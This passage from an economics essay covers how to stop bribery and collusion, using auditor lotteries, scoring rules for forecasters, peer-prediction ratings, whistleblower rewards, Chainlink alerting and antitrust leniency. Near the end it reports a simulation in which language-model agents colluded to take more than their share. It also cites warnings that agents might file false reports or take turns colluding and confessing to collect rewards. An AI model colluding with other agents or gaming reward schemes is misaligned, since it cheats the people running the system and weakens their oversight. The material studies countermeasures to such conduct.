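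Risk aversion weakens the scheme because players may prefer a certain bribe to an uncertain prize. Suppose two players with the number 1 would each prefer a certain £4 million to an even chance of £10.1 million. An organiser could then buy both players' silence for £8 million. The regulator could compensate by raising the prize. Or it could, as Stapenhurst and Clausen propose, make the payments random when the auditor reports *no* evidence, so that producing evidence becomes the safer choice.

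Their organiser also can't use violence or commit to punishing anyone who refuses. If he could make refusing £1 million worse for each player, he could hide the evidence every time for £8.1 million. A later section covers threats.

The players could also try to get rid of their private information by proving their numbers to each other. If they knew that the numbers were 0.8 and 0.6, they would know that a showdown was worth only about £2.5 million to them in total, and would easily agree on a bribe. Stapenhurst and Clausen would prevent this by giving each player a set of fake cards along with the real one, so that showing a card proves nothing. The players could also agree not to look at their numbers. Each would then expect only £2.525 million from a showdown, which would again make a bribe easy to agree on, so the regulator must make sure that they look.

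It must also ensure that winners keep their prizes. If the players could promise to refuse any prize, they would have nothing to lose by hiding the evidence. Von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme has a similar weakness, because it works only if side payments can't depend on what the designer eventually pays. They argue that this is realistic when an inspector's pay for one case is part of a larger salary or comes as better career prospects. A separate cheque for £10.1 million would be much easier to trace, so side payments could more easily depend on it.

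Finally, someone has to draw the numbers and keep them secret. Stapenhurst and Clausen admit that instead of assuming auditors can't be bribed, they assume the operator of the game can't be. A corrupt operator could tell the developer the auditor's number or fix the draw. Casinos address the same suspicion with certified software and regular inspections.

A computer protocol might replace the operator. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a way to play "mental poker" without a dealer. It guards against players who cheat alone, but it doesn't stop players from proving their hands to each other. Stapenhurst and Clausen expect that techniques from electronic voting, which prevent voters from proving how they voted, could prevent this too.

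*Collusion-Free Protocols*, by Lepinski, Micali and shelat, proves that, under certain physical and computational assumptions, a protocol can prevent its participants from colluding while it runs. Such a protocol would stop the players from signalling their numbers through its messages, but they could still meet afterwards to discuss a bribe. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz study contracts that the parties may later renegotiate, and describe a mechanism that existing blockchain programs could run without a third party to enforce it. For Handicap Poker, such a program would have to deliver secret numbers that the players can't prove to anyone else.

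## How should forecasters and raters be paid if someone may bribe them?

Handicap Poker relies on hard evidence, but forecasts and ratings are soft evidence, since anyone can announce a 90% chance of flooding or give a bad plumber five stars. The designer therefore needs something to compare the report with. A forecast can be compared with what eventually happens, but there may be nothing to compare a rating with except other people's ratings.

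### Paying for accuracy

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of a flood is *q* and reports *r*. Let *o* be 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't. A *scoring rule* S(r, o) fixes her payment once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if, for every false report *r*,

E[S(q, o)] > E[S(r, o)],

where both averages use her own belief *q*. Honesty then earns her more on average than any lie.

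The quadratic rule of size *B* pays *B* × [1 − (*o* − *r*)²], where *r* is the reported probability of a flood and *o* is 1 if the flood comes and 0 otherwise. If *B* is 100, a forecast of 0.7 earns 91 if the flood comes and 51 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 79 by reporting 0.7 and 78 by reporting 0.8. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* but reports *r* loses *B*(*r* − *q*)² on average.

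Now suppose she also gains *c* for each unit by which her report rises. She maximises *cr* − *B*(*r* − *q*)², so her best report is

r = q + c/(2B).

With *c* = 10 and *B* = 100, she overstates the probability by 0.05, which gains her 0.5 and costs her 0.25. Raising *B* to 1,000 shrinks the lie to 0.005 but doesn't remove it. The gain from a lie is proportional to its size and the cost is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always gains her more than it costs.

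### Experts who care about the decision

Forecasters usually care about what someone will do with the forecast. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks *n* experts how likely a severe flood is. The city then spends $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times the experts' average forecast. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from higher spending, while one who owns land near the barriers may lose.

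Let *L* be the slope of the decision, here $100 million, and β the city's total budget for paying experts. For this decision, the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose is a quadratic rule of size β/(6*n*) for each expert, plus terms that don't affect her incentives. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who forecasts a 0.9 chance of flooding earns about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't.

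An expert who gains a share *C* of the city's spending gains *CL*/*n* per unit of her report. By the formula above, she overstates the probability by 3*CL*/β. If the experts' shares add up to γ, the city overspends by

3γL²/(nβ).

For example, if one of the 20 experts receives $1,000 for every $1 million the city spends, that expert will overstate the probability by 0.06, and the city will overspend by $300,000.

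The size of her lie doesn't depend on the number of experts, because adding experts reduces her pay and her influence in the same proportion. But the same lie shifts the average less when there are more experts, so the city can reduce the overspending without a larger budget by asking more people, provided that the newcomers have no stake. If every new expert had the same stake, γ would grow with *n* and the overspending would stay the same.

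Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism with strictly proper payments and a limited budget can eliminate this problem, even if the city changes how it uses the forecasts. Part of the proof resembles Goldberg and Hartline's argument about small steps. Under a quadratic rule of size 100, a lie of 0.5 costs an expert 25. If we divide that distance into ten steps, an expert whose true belief lies at the start of a step loses only 0.25 by lying one step. The ten small lies cost 2.5 in total, but their effects on the decision add up to the effect of the single lie of 0.5. With enough steps, at least one of the small lies must gain more than it costs. A similar calculation works for every proper rule.

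The worst case is a decision that changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the city builds a barrier only if the average forecast is at least 0.8. When the honest average is just below 0.8, an expert can change the decision with a lie that costs her almost nothing, and no budget is large enough to prevent this. She has less to gain from a small lie if the city's spending, or its probability of building, rises gradually with the average forecast.

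### Rewarding accuracy where it matters

If the decision is steep in some places and flat in others, the city can move its rewards to the steep part. Wüthrich and colleagues call this the adaptive-payment mechanism. With one expert, moving the report slightly further from her true belief costs her, per unit of movement,

(β/6) × (1 + |f′(r)|/V) × |r − q|,

where *f*′(*r*) is the slope of the decision at her report and *V* is the total amount by which her forecast can change it.

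Suppose the city spends $30 million if the forecast is below 0.4 and $130 million if it is above 0.6, with spending rising steadily in between. Then *V* is 100, and the slope is 500 between 0.4 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere. The bracket equals 6 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 1 elsewhere. If the same increase in spending were spread evenly over all forecasts, the bracket would equal 2 everywhere.

An expert who believes the probability is 0.5 and gains $200 per $1 million spent would overstate it by 0.06 under the even rule, costing the city $30 million, and by 0.02 under the adaptive rule, costing $10 million. The adaptive rule keeps some reward for accuracy in the flat parts, where the forecast can't affect the decision, because the expert would otherwise have no reason to be accurate there.

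### Pricing out a briber

So far the experts have had stakes of their own. Now suppose they have none, but a construction company that earns 5% of the city's spending can give them one. In the model, the company offers each expert a share of whatever the city spends, so it pays a commission even on the $30 million that the city would have spent anyway.

Suppose there are 20 experts, the budget is $5 million, and all the experts think a flood is impossible. If the company offers them 0.1% in total, spending rises by $300,000, which is worth $15,000 to the company. The bribe costs 0.1% of $30.3 million, or $30,300, so the company would lose money by offering it. If the budget were $1 million, the same offer would raise spending by $1.5 million, and the company would pay $31,500 to gain $75,000.

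To find the threshold, let *v* be the company's share of the spending and *A* the amount the city would spend on honest forecasts. If the company gives away a total share γ, its payoff is

(v − γ) × (A + 3γL²/(nβ)).

This falls from the start, so that even the smallest bribe loses money, if

β/v ≥ 3L²/(nA).

The budget must therefore be on the order of *L*²/*n* relative to the briber's value. In the worst case for this city, where *A* is $30 million, the threshold with 20 experts is $2.5 million.

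Even the smallest bribe costs the company a commission on the entire honest budget. An expert with her own stake faces no such threshold. She already owns her share, so a very small lie costs her almost nothing.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove a general version of this result with a more conservative constant, which doubles the required budget in this example. Then $100 million is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100. They also prove that every mechanism fails for some beliefs if the budget is too small, but with 20 experts that proof covers only budgets below about $5,900. The budget proven to be enough and the budget proven to be too small depend on *L* and *n* in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor, but they are far apart.

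The guarantee doesn't require the experts to coordinate on honesty. Their official pay depends on the weather and their own forecasts, so a briber can't make honesty unprofitable by changing what each expert expects the others to say, which is how the P + epsilon attack works.

### Bribes that the model leaves out

The threshold depends on the company paying for spending that would have happened anyway. If the city would spend nothing when honest forecasts are zero, *A* is zero and no budget is large enough. Wüthrich and colleagues therefore require the decision to have a positive minimum.

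A more careful briber can avoid the problem even when the minimum is positive. Suppose the company knows that the honest average forecast is 0.5, which would lead the city to spend $80 million. It can offer the experts 0.1% of any spending *above* $80 million. They have the same reason to exaggerate as before, so spending again rises by $300,000. The company still gains $15,000 but now pays only $300. If the city raises its budget, the experts exaggerate less, but the bribe remains profitable.

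The company could also pay for the forecasts themselves. If it offers an expert a fixed sum per unit of her report, it pays for the honest part as well as the exaggeration, so the same calculation as before gives a threshold, now 3*vL*/*q*. This doesn't depend on the number of experts, so adding more no longer helps. Each expert's official pay falls as the panel grows, which makes her report cheaper to buy.

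| What the company pays for | Budget that deters it, with 20 experts and honest forecasts of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| All of the city's spending | $0.94 million |
| Each expert's whole forecast | $30 million |
| Spending above $80 million | No budget is enough |
| The part of each forecast above 0.5 | No budget is enough |

The guarantee is therefore much weaker against a briber who can predict the honest outcome. It works better against a company that gives experts a general stake in its business than against one that can write a precise contract. The city could keep individual forecasts secret, which would prevent the company from paying experts based on their forecasts unless they could prove what they had submitted. But the city's spending would still be public, so the company could pay the experts if spending exceeded a chosen level.

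Setting the level is harder for a company that is unsure of the honest outcome. If the level is too low, the company pays for spending that would have happened anyway, and if it is too high, a small exaggeration earns the experts nothing. Myerson's method is a natural way to measure this protection, with each expert's honest forecast as her type.

Resisting even the bribes in the model can require an impractically large panel. An early simulation by Wüthrich and colleagues used data on 75 farmers in Uganda, who each borrowed about $80, and 32 people who predicted which farmers would repay. If a briber stood to gain the full value of a loan, as they assumed, the lender needed around 100,000 forecasters per loan before it could profitably use their reports, and each forecaster would have earned too little to justify any research. A newer version of the paper, however, reports that the mechanism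 can raise a lender's profit in a realistic setting.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide some field evidence that forecasts can be manipulated. Wüthrich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rasooly and Rozzi in which manipulated prices stayed distorted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders.

### Ratings that nobody can check

Unlike a flood forecast, a customer's report on her plumber can't be checked against a later event. *Peer prediction* instead pays her according to how well her report fits another customer's. Like Crémer and McLean's bets, it relies on correlation between what the two people know.

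*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one satisfies 15%. Alice thinks another customer will be satisfied with probability 0.87 if she gets good service and 0.39 if she gets bad service.

A review site pays her only if her report matches another customer's. A matching positive report earns $1.54 and a matching negative one earns $2.62. If the other customer is honest, Alice can expect:

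| Her experience | If she reports good service | If she reports bad service |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad service | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty earns her $1 more in both cases. The designer can set this margin above any bribe it expects, but all the payments rise in proportion. If a rival plumber would pay $500 for a false report, the site must pay about $700 per honest report on average.

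This protects only against a rival who bribes one customer. If he persuades both to report bad service, their reports always match and each earns the full payment for a negative report, which is $2.62 at the original scale. Honest reporting earns each about $1.40 on average, so they would gain from lying together even without a bribe.

### Making unanimity unprofitable

Jurca and Faltings reduce this problem by comparing each report with several others. Even a good plumber disappoints some customers, so perfect agreement is suspicious. With four customers, the site can pay for a report only when exactly two of the other three agree with it. In Alice's example, their formula sets the payment at about $12.37 for a negative report and $6.29 for a positive one. Honest customers earn about $1.82 on average and would lose at least $1 by being the only one to lie.

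If all four always report bad service, they now earn nothing. The site adds a tiny reward for contradicting three unanimous reports, so each would rather switch. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed rule. The scheme needs at least four reports because, with fewer, the site can't reward one mixed result after good service and a different one after bad service.

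Customers have a better plan if they can take different roles. Three agree to always report bad service, and the fourth agrees to always report good service. The three earn $12.37 each, and the fourth earns only the tiny reward for dissent. No customer gains by changing her report, so the plan is an equilibrium.

The fourth customer would do better if everyone were honest, so she has a reason to stay out of the plan. The site can also break the plan by giving the tiny reward for unanimity instead of dissent. The fourth customer would then prefer to join the majority, and everyone would earn almost nothing. With four customers, the only equilibria under this rule other than honesty are unanimous ones, which leave everyone worse off.

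Both versions fail if the agents can make side payments. The three can pay the fourth $3 to cooperate, more than she would earn honestly, and still keep more than $11 each.

### What the designer can guarantee

The possible guarantees depend on who can collude, whether they can take different roles, and whether they can pay one another:

| Who can collude | What they can arrange | Best available guarantee |
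|---|---|---|
| Everyone | One rule for all, no side payments | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all follow the same rule |
| Everyone | Different roles chosen before the service, no side payments | Other equilibria exist, but each makes someone worse off than honesty does |
| Everyone | Different roles chosen after the service | None |
| Everyone | Side payments | None |
| Some, while the rest are honest | One rule for all colluders, no side payments | Honesty was the only equilibrium for colluders in every simulated case, but there is no general proof |
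| Some, while the rest are honest | Different roles, no side payments | Honesty can be the colluders' only equilibrium, and can be dominant if at most half collude |
| Some, while the rest are honest | Side payments or fake identities | Honesty earns the group most, even if only one report comes from outside it |

The timing matters because a payment can depend only on reports. Suppose Alice learns what the other three will report before she chooses her own. To keep her honest, the site must pay more for a positive report than a negative one if her service was good, and less if it was bad. But for any report she makes, the site sees the same four reports whether her service was good or bad, so it can't do both.

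When some customers are certain to be honest, the site can use their reports even if it doesn't know who they are. The strongest guarantee makes honesty best for each colluder whatever the other colluders do, assuming that everyone outside the group is honest. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible if more than half of the customers collude, because the colluders' reports can then offset any pattern in the honest ones, but it is often possible at exactly half. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, the extra cost was close to zero while less than a third of the customers colluded, but grew exponentially beyond that.

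Fake identities are a form of collusion with side payments, since one person collects all the money. Jurca and Faltings treat all of that person's accounts as one forecaster. If Alice controls five accounts out of six, the number of positive reports she submits implies a probability that the sixth report will be positive. The site can design its payments so that her total income follows a proper scoring rule for that implied forecast. She then earns the most by reporting exactly what she observed.

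One honest outsider is therefore enough in theory, but the payments become very large once a group controls more than half of the reports. The site's operator must also know how many accounts the group controls. A scheme designed for five fake accounts may give someone who controls three a reason to lie, although Jurca and Faltings think this is unlikely to matter in practice.

These guarantees mostly concern what customers can earn from the site. An outsider can still bribe a customer to lie by offering more than the extra amount the site pays for honesty. The guarantees also require that the site know how often good and bad plumbers satisfy their customers, and that customers share its beliefs.

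Wüthrich and colleagues say they know of no pure peer-prediction model that deals with outside interests the way theirs does, but they mention a 2026 model by Moroz that combines peer prediction with occasional checks. In it, bribers try to influence reports, people can challenge the combined result, and the designer can then pay to discover the truth. In equilibrium, the system still works like peer prediction. Because a check is possible, an honest report can be compared with the truth as well as with other reports, but only if the designer has a trustworthy way to discover the truth.

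### Inspectors who check other inspectors

A designer that can't discover the truth itself might hire a second inspector to check the first. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) explains why this may fail even without bribery. Suppose a sports authority sends two blood samples from an athlete to two laboratories, one after the other, and neither laboratory cares whether the athlete took drugs.

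The second laboratory uses up the last sample, so nobody can contradict it. If it gains from a particular result, it can report that result whatever the sample contains. If it gains nothing either way, it has no reason to pay for a test. In both cases its report is no evidence about the athlete, so the authority can't use it to check the first laboratory, which then has no reason to be honest either.

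More samples don't solve the problem if their number has a known limit. With 1,000 samples, the last laboratory has no reason to test its sample, so the one before it has no reason to either, and so on back to the first. Strulovici proves that no bounded rewards and punishments can prevent this when testing is costly and the laboratories report in sequence.

Evidence that never runs out makes honest reporting possible. Anyone can reread a mathematical proof, physicists can always weigh another electron, and a plumber who keeps working produces new evidence with every job. The designer can then reward investigators whose reports are supported by later findings and punish those whose reports are contradicted. Strulovici shows that large enough payments can make the final conclusion as reliable as the designer wants. Evidence can be more limited in auditing, where one auditor may be the only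 person who ever sees a particular document.

Asking the laboratories to report at the same time can help, as peer prediction does, but they can still agree on a result in advance. They could also coordinate with a corrupt sports authority, so someone would have to monitor the authority too.

Bribery creates a further problem. Strulovici summarises a 2019 result about a chain in which each inspector checks the one before and can take money from that inspector to hide wrongdoing. Two requirements make the payments grow along the chain:

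- The reward for exposing someone must exceed that person's punishment, or the two could both gain from a bribe.
- The punishment for a false accusation must exceed the reward for making an accusation, or inspectors would invent them.

Suppose the original suspect would lose 100 if exposed. The first inspector's reward must exceed 100. If the second inspector detects only half of all false accusations, and the first keeps the reward either way, the punishment for a false accusation must exceed 200. The second inspector's reward for exposing a false accusation must therefore exceed 200, and the punishment for wrongly claiming to have found one must exceed 400. At this rate, the tenth inspector's reward must exceed 51,200. This reasoning leads to the unbounded rewards in the result that Stapenhurst and Clausen cite.

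The chain can stop at an inspector who cares about the truth, or at an event that reveals it publicly, such as the flood in the forecasters' case. Strulovici adds that it can be enough for people to believe that such an inspector exists. If everyone thinks the second laboratory is honest, the authority can use its report to keep the first laboratory honest, even if the second is corrupt.

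## Do rewards for whistleblowers break up a bribed group?

Rewards grow along Strulovici's chain because each inspector can sell their silence on their own. A group is harder to bribe if any one of several agents can produce the same evidence, because a single report is enough to make the bribe fail. The designer can exploit this by paying the most to an agent who reports when no one else does.

Suppose *n* agents have the evidence and the designer promises *R* to an agent who is the only one to report it. An agent who expects the others to keep quiet will refuse any bribe below *R*, so the briber must pay at least *nR* in total.

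The hotel regulator could offer the two auditors a single pot of £5.05 million instead of promising that much to each. An auditor who reports alone takes all of it, and if both report, they split it. The developer must still pay £10.1 million for silence, but the regulator never pays more than £5.05 million. With ten auditors, a pot of £1.01 million would be enough. Handicap Poker achieves a similar saving, and the regulator doesn't need to know who broke the deal.

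Fear that someone else will report makes silence more expensive. Suppose a silent auditor loses λ if her colleague reports, and the developer pays a bribe *b* only if no evidence comes out. If she thinks her colleague will report with probability *p*, silence is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*λ to her. Reporting is worth at least (1 − *p*)*R*. She therefore stays silent only if

b ≥ R + λp/(1 − p).

She needs a bribe of £6.05 million if the pot is £5.05 million, the penalty is £1 million and there is a 50% chance that her colleague reports. Two such bribes cost more than the hotel is worth.

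These sums apply when the developer makes a separate deal with each auditor. He could instead offer one binding contract that takes effect only if both sign. If either refuses, both are free to report, and each gets half the pot, or £2.525 million. Each auditor does better to accept any larger offer, so the developer can bribe both for a total of just over £5.05 million.

### Taking the reward from agents who stay silent

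A designer can offer a large reward without spending more by taking the money from the colluders' deposits. *Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for Chainlink, a network of computers, or *nodes*, that supplies prices and other outside information to programs on blockchains.

Each of *n* nodes deposits an amount *d* and reports a value, and the network publishes a combined result. Any node can dispute the result by raising an alert, which sends the question to a slower and more expensive "second tier" of judges. If the judges agree with the alert, the nodes that reported wrongly lose their deposits, and a single alerting node receives them all. A node that raises a false alert loses a separate deposit.

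If the question has a yes-or-no answer, a wrong result requires wrong reports from a majority of the nodes. An alert is therefore worth at least *d*(*n* + 1)/2. The nodes take turns to alert in a random order, and each gets its chance if those before it stay silent. The briber must therefore pay this amount to all *n* nodes, which costs him

d × n(n + 1)/2.

The cost of bribery grows with the square of the number of nodes. In an example from Breidenbach and colleagues, 100 nodes deposit $20,000 each. The deposits total $2 million, but a briber would need about $100 million. With 300 nodes, the briber would need about $900 million.

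The white paper did not prove that this works. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2026) analyses a simpler version of the proposal. Breidenbach and Ari Juels, who had both worked on the original, collaborated on the analysis. In the paper's model, something has happened that the nodes should report, and any node can prove it. If at least one node reports, the silent ones can lose their deposits.

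With 11 nodes and deposits of 10 each, their formulas give these prices for complete silence:

| Rule | Most that a lone reporter can earn | Price of silencing all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters share a fixed reward of 10, and the designer destroys the deposits of silent nodes | 10 | At most 220 |
| Nodes take turns, and the first to report gets the deposits of those who passed | 100 | 550 |
| All nodes decide at once, and reporters share the deposits of silent nodes | 100 | 1,100 |

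If the designer adds no money of its own, no rule with deposits of this size can raise the price above 1,210.

Taking turns halves the price of bribing the nodes because the early ones have little to gain by reporting. The first node has no deposits to collect, while the eleventh can collect ten. Delaying the alert is cheaper still. To delay it by three turns, a briber must pay the first three nodes about 10, 20 and 30, since each gives up its reward and loses its deposit when the fourth node reports.

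Breidenbach and colleagues argued that sharing the reward among all the alerting nodes would make bribery much cheaper. Mouallem and Eyal's results show that sharing does no harm if the nodes decide at the same time. The cost of bribing a node depends on how much it would earn by alerting while everyone else stayed silent, and in that case it would keep the whole reward.

### A loss on average is not a guarantee

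When all the nodes decide at once, a node always reports if its bribe is below 10 and always stays silent if the bribe is above 100. Between those amounts, its best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose the bribe is 50, and the briber pays it whether or not the attack works. If everyone else reports, a node that takes the bribe gains 40 after losing its deposit. If everyone else stays silent, it gains 100 by reporting, which is more than the bribe.

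The nodes therefore have to randomise if they all follow the same strategy. At a bribe of 50, each stays silent about 83% of the time, so all 11 stay silent about 13% of the time. The briber pays about 457 on average and breaks even only if a successful attack is worth nearly 3,500. Mouallem and Eyal prove that no set of bribes is profitable on average unless success is worth more than 1,100. They also show that this holds even if the briber pays only after a successful attack.

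But a briber willing to lose money could still suppress the alert 13% of the time, with a budget of only 550. Mouallem and Eyal define bribery resistance as a guarantee that an alert gets through, but for simultaneous decisions they prove only that a profit-seeking briber has no reason to try to suppress it.

The rule also fails if nodes can prove their choices to one another before the deadline. Handicap Poker fails in the same way if players can prove their numbers. One of Mouallem and Eyal's solutions is to run part of each node's program in secure hardware that hides the node's choice until enough time has passed.

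A binding group contract is a more serious problem. Suppose a briber's contract takes effect only when all 11 nodes have signed and put up collateral of more than 100 each, which a node loses if it reports. If one node refuses to sign, all 11 report, so there are no deposits to share and each earns nothing. Even a tiny payment is therefore enough to make a node sign. A blockchain program could enforce such a contract, because everyone can see who has reported. The main obstacle is that each node needs collateral of ten times its official deposit. Mouallem and Eyal's proofs cover only separate offers to individual nodes.

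### The judges, and what Chainlink has deployed

The Chainlink proposal assumes that nobody can corrupt the second tier. It also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the nodes outright and can't delay their messages for long. Breidenbach and colleagues suggest choosing judges from the most experienced and reliable nodes, because these would risk losing future fees if they lied.

*Mitigating game theoretic vulnerabilities in Chainlink*, a student seminar paper from Delft by Dekker, Ersoy and Erkin, mainly challenges this assumption. It compares a node's payoffs with honest and dishonest judges. If the judges are honest, a node should report the truth unless lying earns it more than the deposits it could win. If the judges are dishonest, an honest node loses its deposit, so lying becomes the better choice. Users can't tell whether the judges are honest, because they don't know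 how much the judges value their future fees.

A briber can therefore ignore the $100 million and buy the judges, if that is cheaper. Dekker and colleagues propose making the judges lock up a known amount of Chainlink's token, LINK. If the judges lied, a majority of token holders could start a new version of the network in which those tokens no longer existed. Users could therefore compare what the judges stand to lose with what a lie would be worth. This defence works only if the market accepts the new version as the real one.

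Chainlink has deployed a much simpler system. The first version, in December 2022, paid rewards for alerts, which Chainlink described as groundwork for later penalties. The second, in November 2023, had room for 45 million LINK in deposits, about 8% of the tokens then in circulation, according to The Block's *Chainlink upgrades staking mechanism with 45 million LINK pool* (2023).

At its launch, the second version covered only one fault, a period of more than three hours without an update to the published price of ether in dollars. Chainlink pays 7,000 LINK to whoever raises a valid alert and takes 700 LINK from each node operator responsible for that price. These were still the published rules in November 2025. Because they cover late updates and not false prices, they need no judges. Anyone can see on the blockchain when the last update arrived.

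Because the reward is fixed, the cost of bribing everyone to stay silent rises only in proportion to the number of possible reporters, but there may be thousands of them. Node operators have the first 20 minutes to raise the alert, and after that any member of the public with a deposit can do so. The public's share of the pool is 40.875 million LINK, with a limit of 15,000 LINK per account, so a full pool contains at least 2,725 public accounts. Paying each account 7,000 LINK would cost about 19 million LINK, although one person can hold several accounts.

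### Bribes to leave a report out

A briber can also pay whoever records the reports instead of paying the reporters. On a blockchain, the validator who assembles the next block decides which reports to include and in what order. Many programs pay a fixed reward for the first valid report, so reporters bribe the validator to put theirs first. In *Prrr*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1,000 competing reports a day on Ethereum, costing about 14 times as much as a typical transaction in the same block.

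Most of the reward then goes to the validator. Chen and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid if the rules treat all reports alike. Suppose the rules limit how many reports enter the blockchain, reward reporters in proportion to how many reports they produce, and get a report recorded promptly. Reporters then earn nothing if there are more reports than the limit allows.

The proposed solution, Personal Random Rewards for Reporting, gives each report a random value. The validator is supposed to include the two reports with the highest values. It earns the second-highest value, and the reporter with the highest value earns the difference between the two. If the values are 100, 70 and 40, the validator earns 70 and the top reporter earns 30.

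Bribes to omit a report no longer help:

| Reports the validator includes | Validator earns | Reporter with 100 earns | Reporter with 70 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 and 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 and 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

If the reporter with 70 bribes the validator to leave out the top report, the reporter gains 30 and the validator loses 30, so together they gain nothing. The same is true if the top reporter pays to exclude the runner-up. Chen and colleagues prove that honest play is an equilibrium and that reporters gain nothing by colluding or using several identities.

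An outsider who wants every report left out must pay each successive validator more than the 70 it would give up, until the deadline passes. The protection against him therefore depends on the size of the rewards and the number of blocks. In exchange, anyone can take part, whereas the Chainlink proposal and Mouallem and Eyal's rules require a fixed group of reporters with deposits.

In 2017, Ortner and Chassang used secret wages to give identical inspectors different incentives to refuse a bribe. Their work predates the mechanism by Chen and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first in any field to create differences between participants on purpose.

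### The first cartel member to confess

Competition law relies on the same fear of being reported. Under a *leniency* policy, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, and the others may get reduced penalties for cooperating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European case about truck prices. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. In the United States, the first firm to confess is guaranteed amnesty from criminal prosecution.

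Suppose a firm will earn another 100 from a cartel if nobody confesses, but will pay a fine of 150 if its partner does. If it thinks its partner will confess with probability *p*, it expects to earn 100 − 250*p* by staying silent. Under leniency, a firm that confesses first pays no fine but earns nothing more from the cartel, so it confesses only if *p* is above 0.4. If the authority also pays a reward of 60, the firm confesses when *p* is above 0.16. With a reward above 100, it would confess even if it were certain that its partner would stay silent.

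A large enough reward therefore works even when the firms trust each other, unlike leniency alone. But the reward must be no larger than the total fines that the others actually pay, or the firms could profit by staging an offence and reporting it. For example, if the authority pays 200 to the firm that confesses and fines the other 150, the two can share a profit of 50.

It is hard to rely on a single witness if the reward has to stay below the fine. If exposure would cost a suspect a fine of 150, he will pay up to 150 for silence, so a lone witness needs a reward above 150. But with a reward that large, the two of them could profit by staging an offence. If three witnesses each have the evidence, the suspect has to bribe all three, and can offer them an average of at most 50 each. The authority then only needs to offer a reward just above 50, well below the fine.

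The Chainlink proposal automatically stays within the limit, because the reward comes from the colluders' deposits. In the deployed version, each operator's penalty is 700 LINK and the reward is 7,000 LINK, so at least ten operators are needed for the penalties to cover the reward. With fewer, the operators could profit by causing an outage and having one of them, or a friend, report it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the two main American financial regulators pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, which is far below the limit. The paper covers 30 well-known whistleblowers, mostly employees of large organisations. Money appeared to motivate 27% of them, although rewards were rarely available, and at least 87% had moral reasons. The sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet, so it can't show how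 many more people a reward would persuade.

### Leniency and immunity in the laboratory

*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly set prices and could form cartels at the risk of a fine. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because participants used reports to punish partners who cheated. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived were more stable. When reporters also earned a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

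The economist Kaushik Basu made a related proposal in 2011 for bribes that officials demand for services people are already entitled to. He argued that the law should punish only the official, so that the payer could report the bribe without being punished. Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) tested this in an experiment in *Letting the Briber Go Free* and found that it could reduce bribery significantly. It worked less well when the payer had little to gain from reporting or the official could retaliate.

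One-sided liability suits these cases because the payer is a victim. But the hotel developer offers the bribe and profits from it, so immunity would give him no reason to report the auditor. Giving the auditor immunity instead would make it safer for her to take the money and report him later.

### Groups of AI agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested a reward of this kind on AI agents. In their simulation, ten agents controlled by language models chose tasks worth 100 each, and some could collude to take more than their share. Each agent paid a deposit, and the first to report a cartel with valid evidence received the other members' deposits. Without deposits, the collusion rate was 100%. With a deposit of 1,000, it fell to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only to 63% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which needed a deposit of 2,000 to reach zero. When reporters had to reveal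 themselves, DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. The paper's proof that reporting is always profitable would require far larger deposits, up to 50,000 for 1,000 tasks. The simulation therefore shows how particular models react to penalties and rewards when an honest manager can check every report.

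Idowu and colleagues propose a wider set of tools but don't test them. They suggest immunity for the first agent to disclose a collusive plan, bounties for agents that report others, and separate agents whose only job is to watch for collusion. They also warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Some agents may learn to collude without any internal representation of having done so, and would then have nothing to confess. And because developers can easily copy or reset an agent, the threat of later punishment may do little to deter it. A deposit paid in advance avoids part of this problem, since the owner loses the money even if the agent returns under a new name.

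## What changes when reporters can be threatened or can extort?

An agent who turns down a bribe still gets whatever the official scheme pays. Most proofs of collusion-proofness depend on this, because it sets the minimum bribe. A threat removes that minimum. Suppose the hotel regulator promises an auditor £10.1 million for evidence, but the developer can cost her £12 million in lost business if she produces it. She is then better off hiding the evidence, even without a bribe.

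A threat can also be much cheaper than a bribe. The developer has to pay whenever a bribe works, but if he can see who reported, he has to carry out a threat only when it fails. Having several witnesses with the same evidence therefore gives much less protection than it did in the last section, because bribing ten witnesses costs ten times as much as bribing one, while threatening all ten costs nothing if they all stay silent.

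### Silencing an inspector

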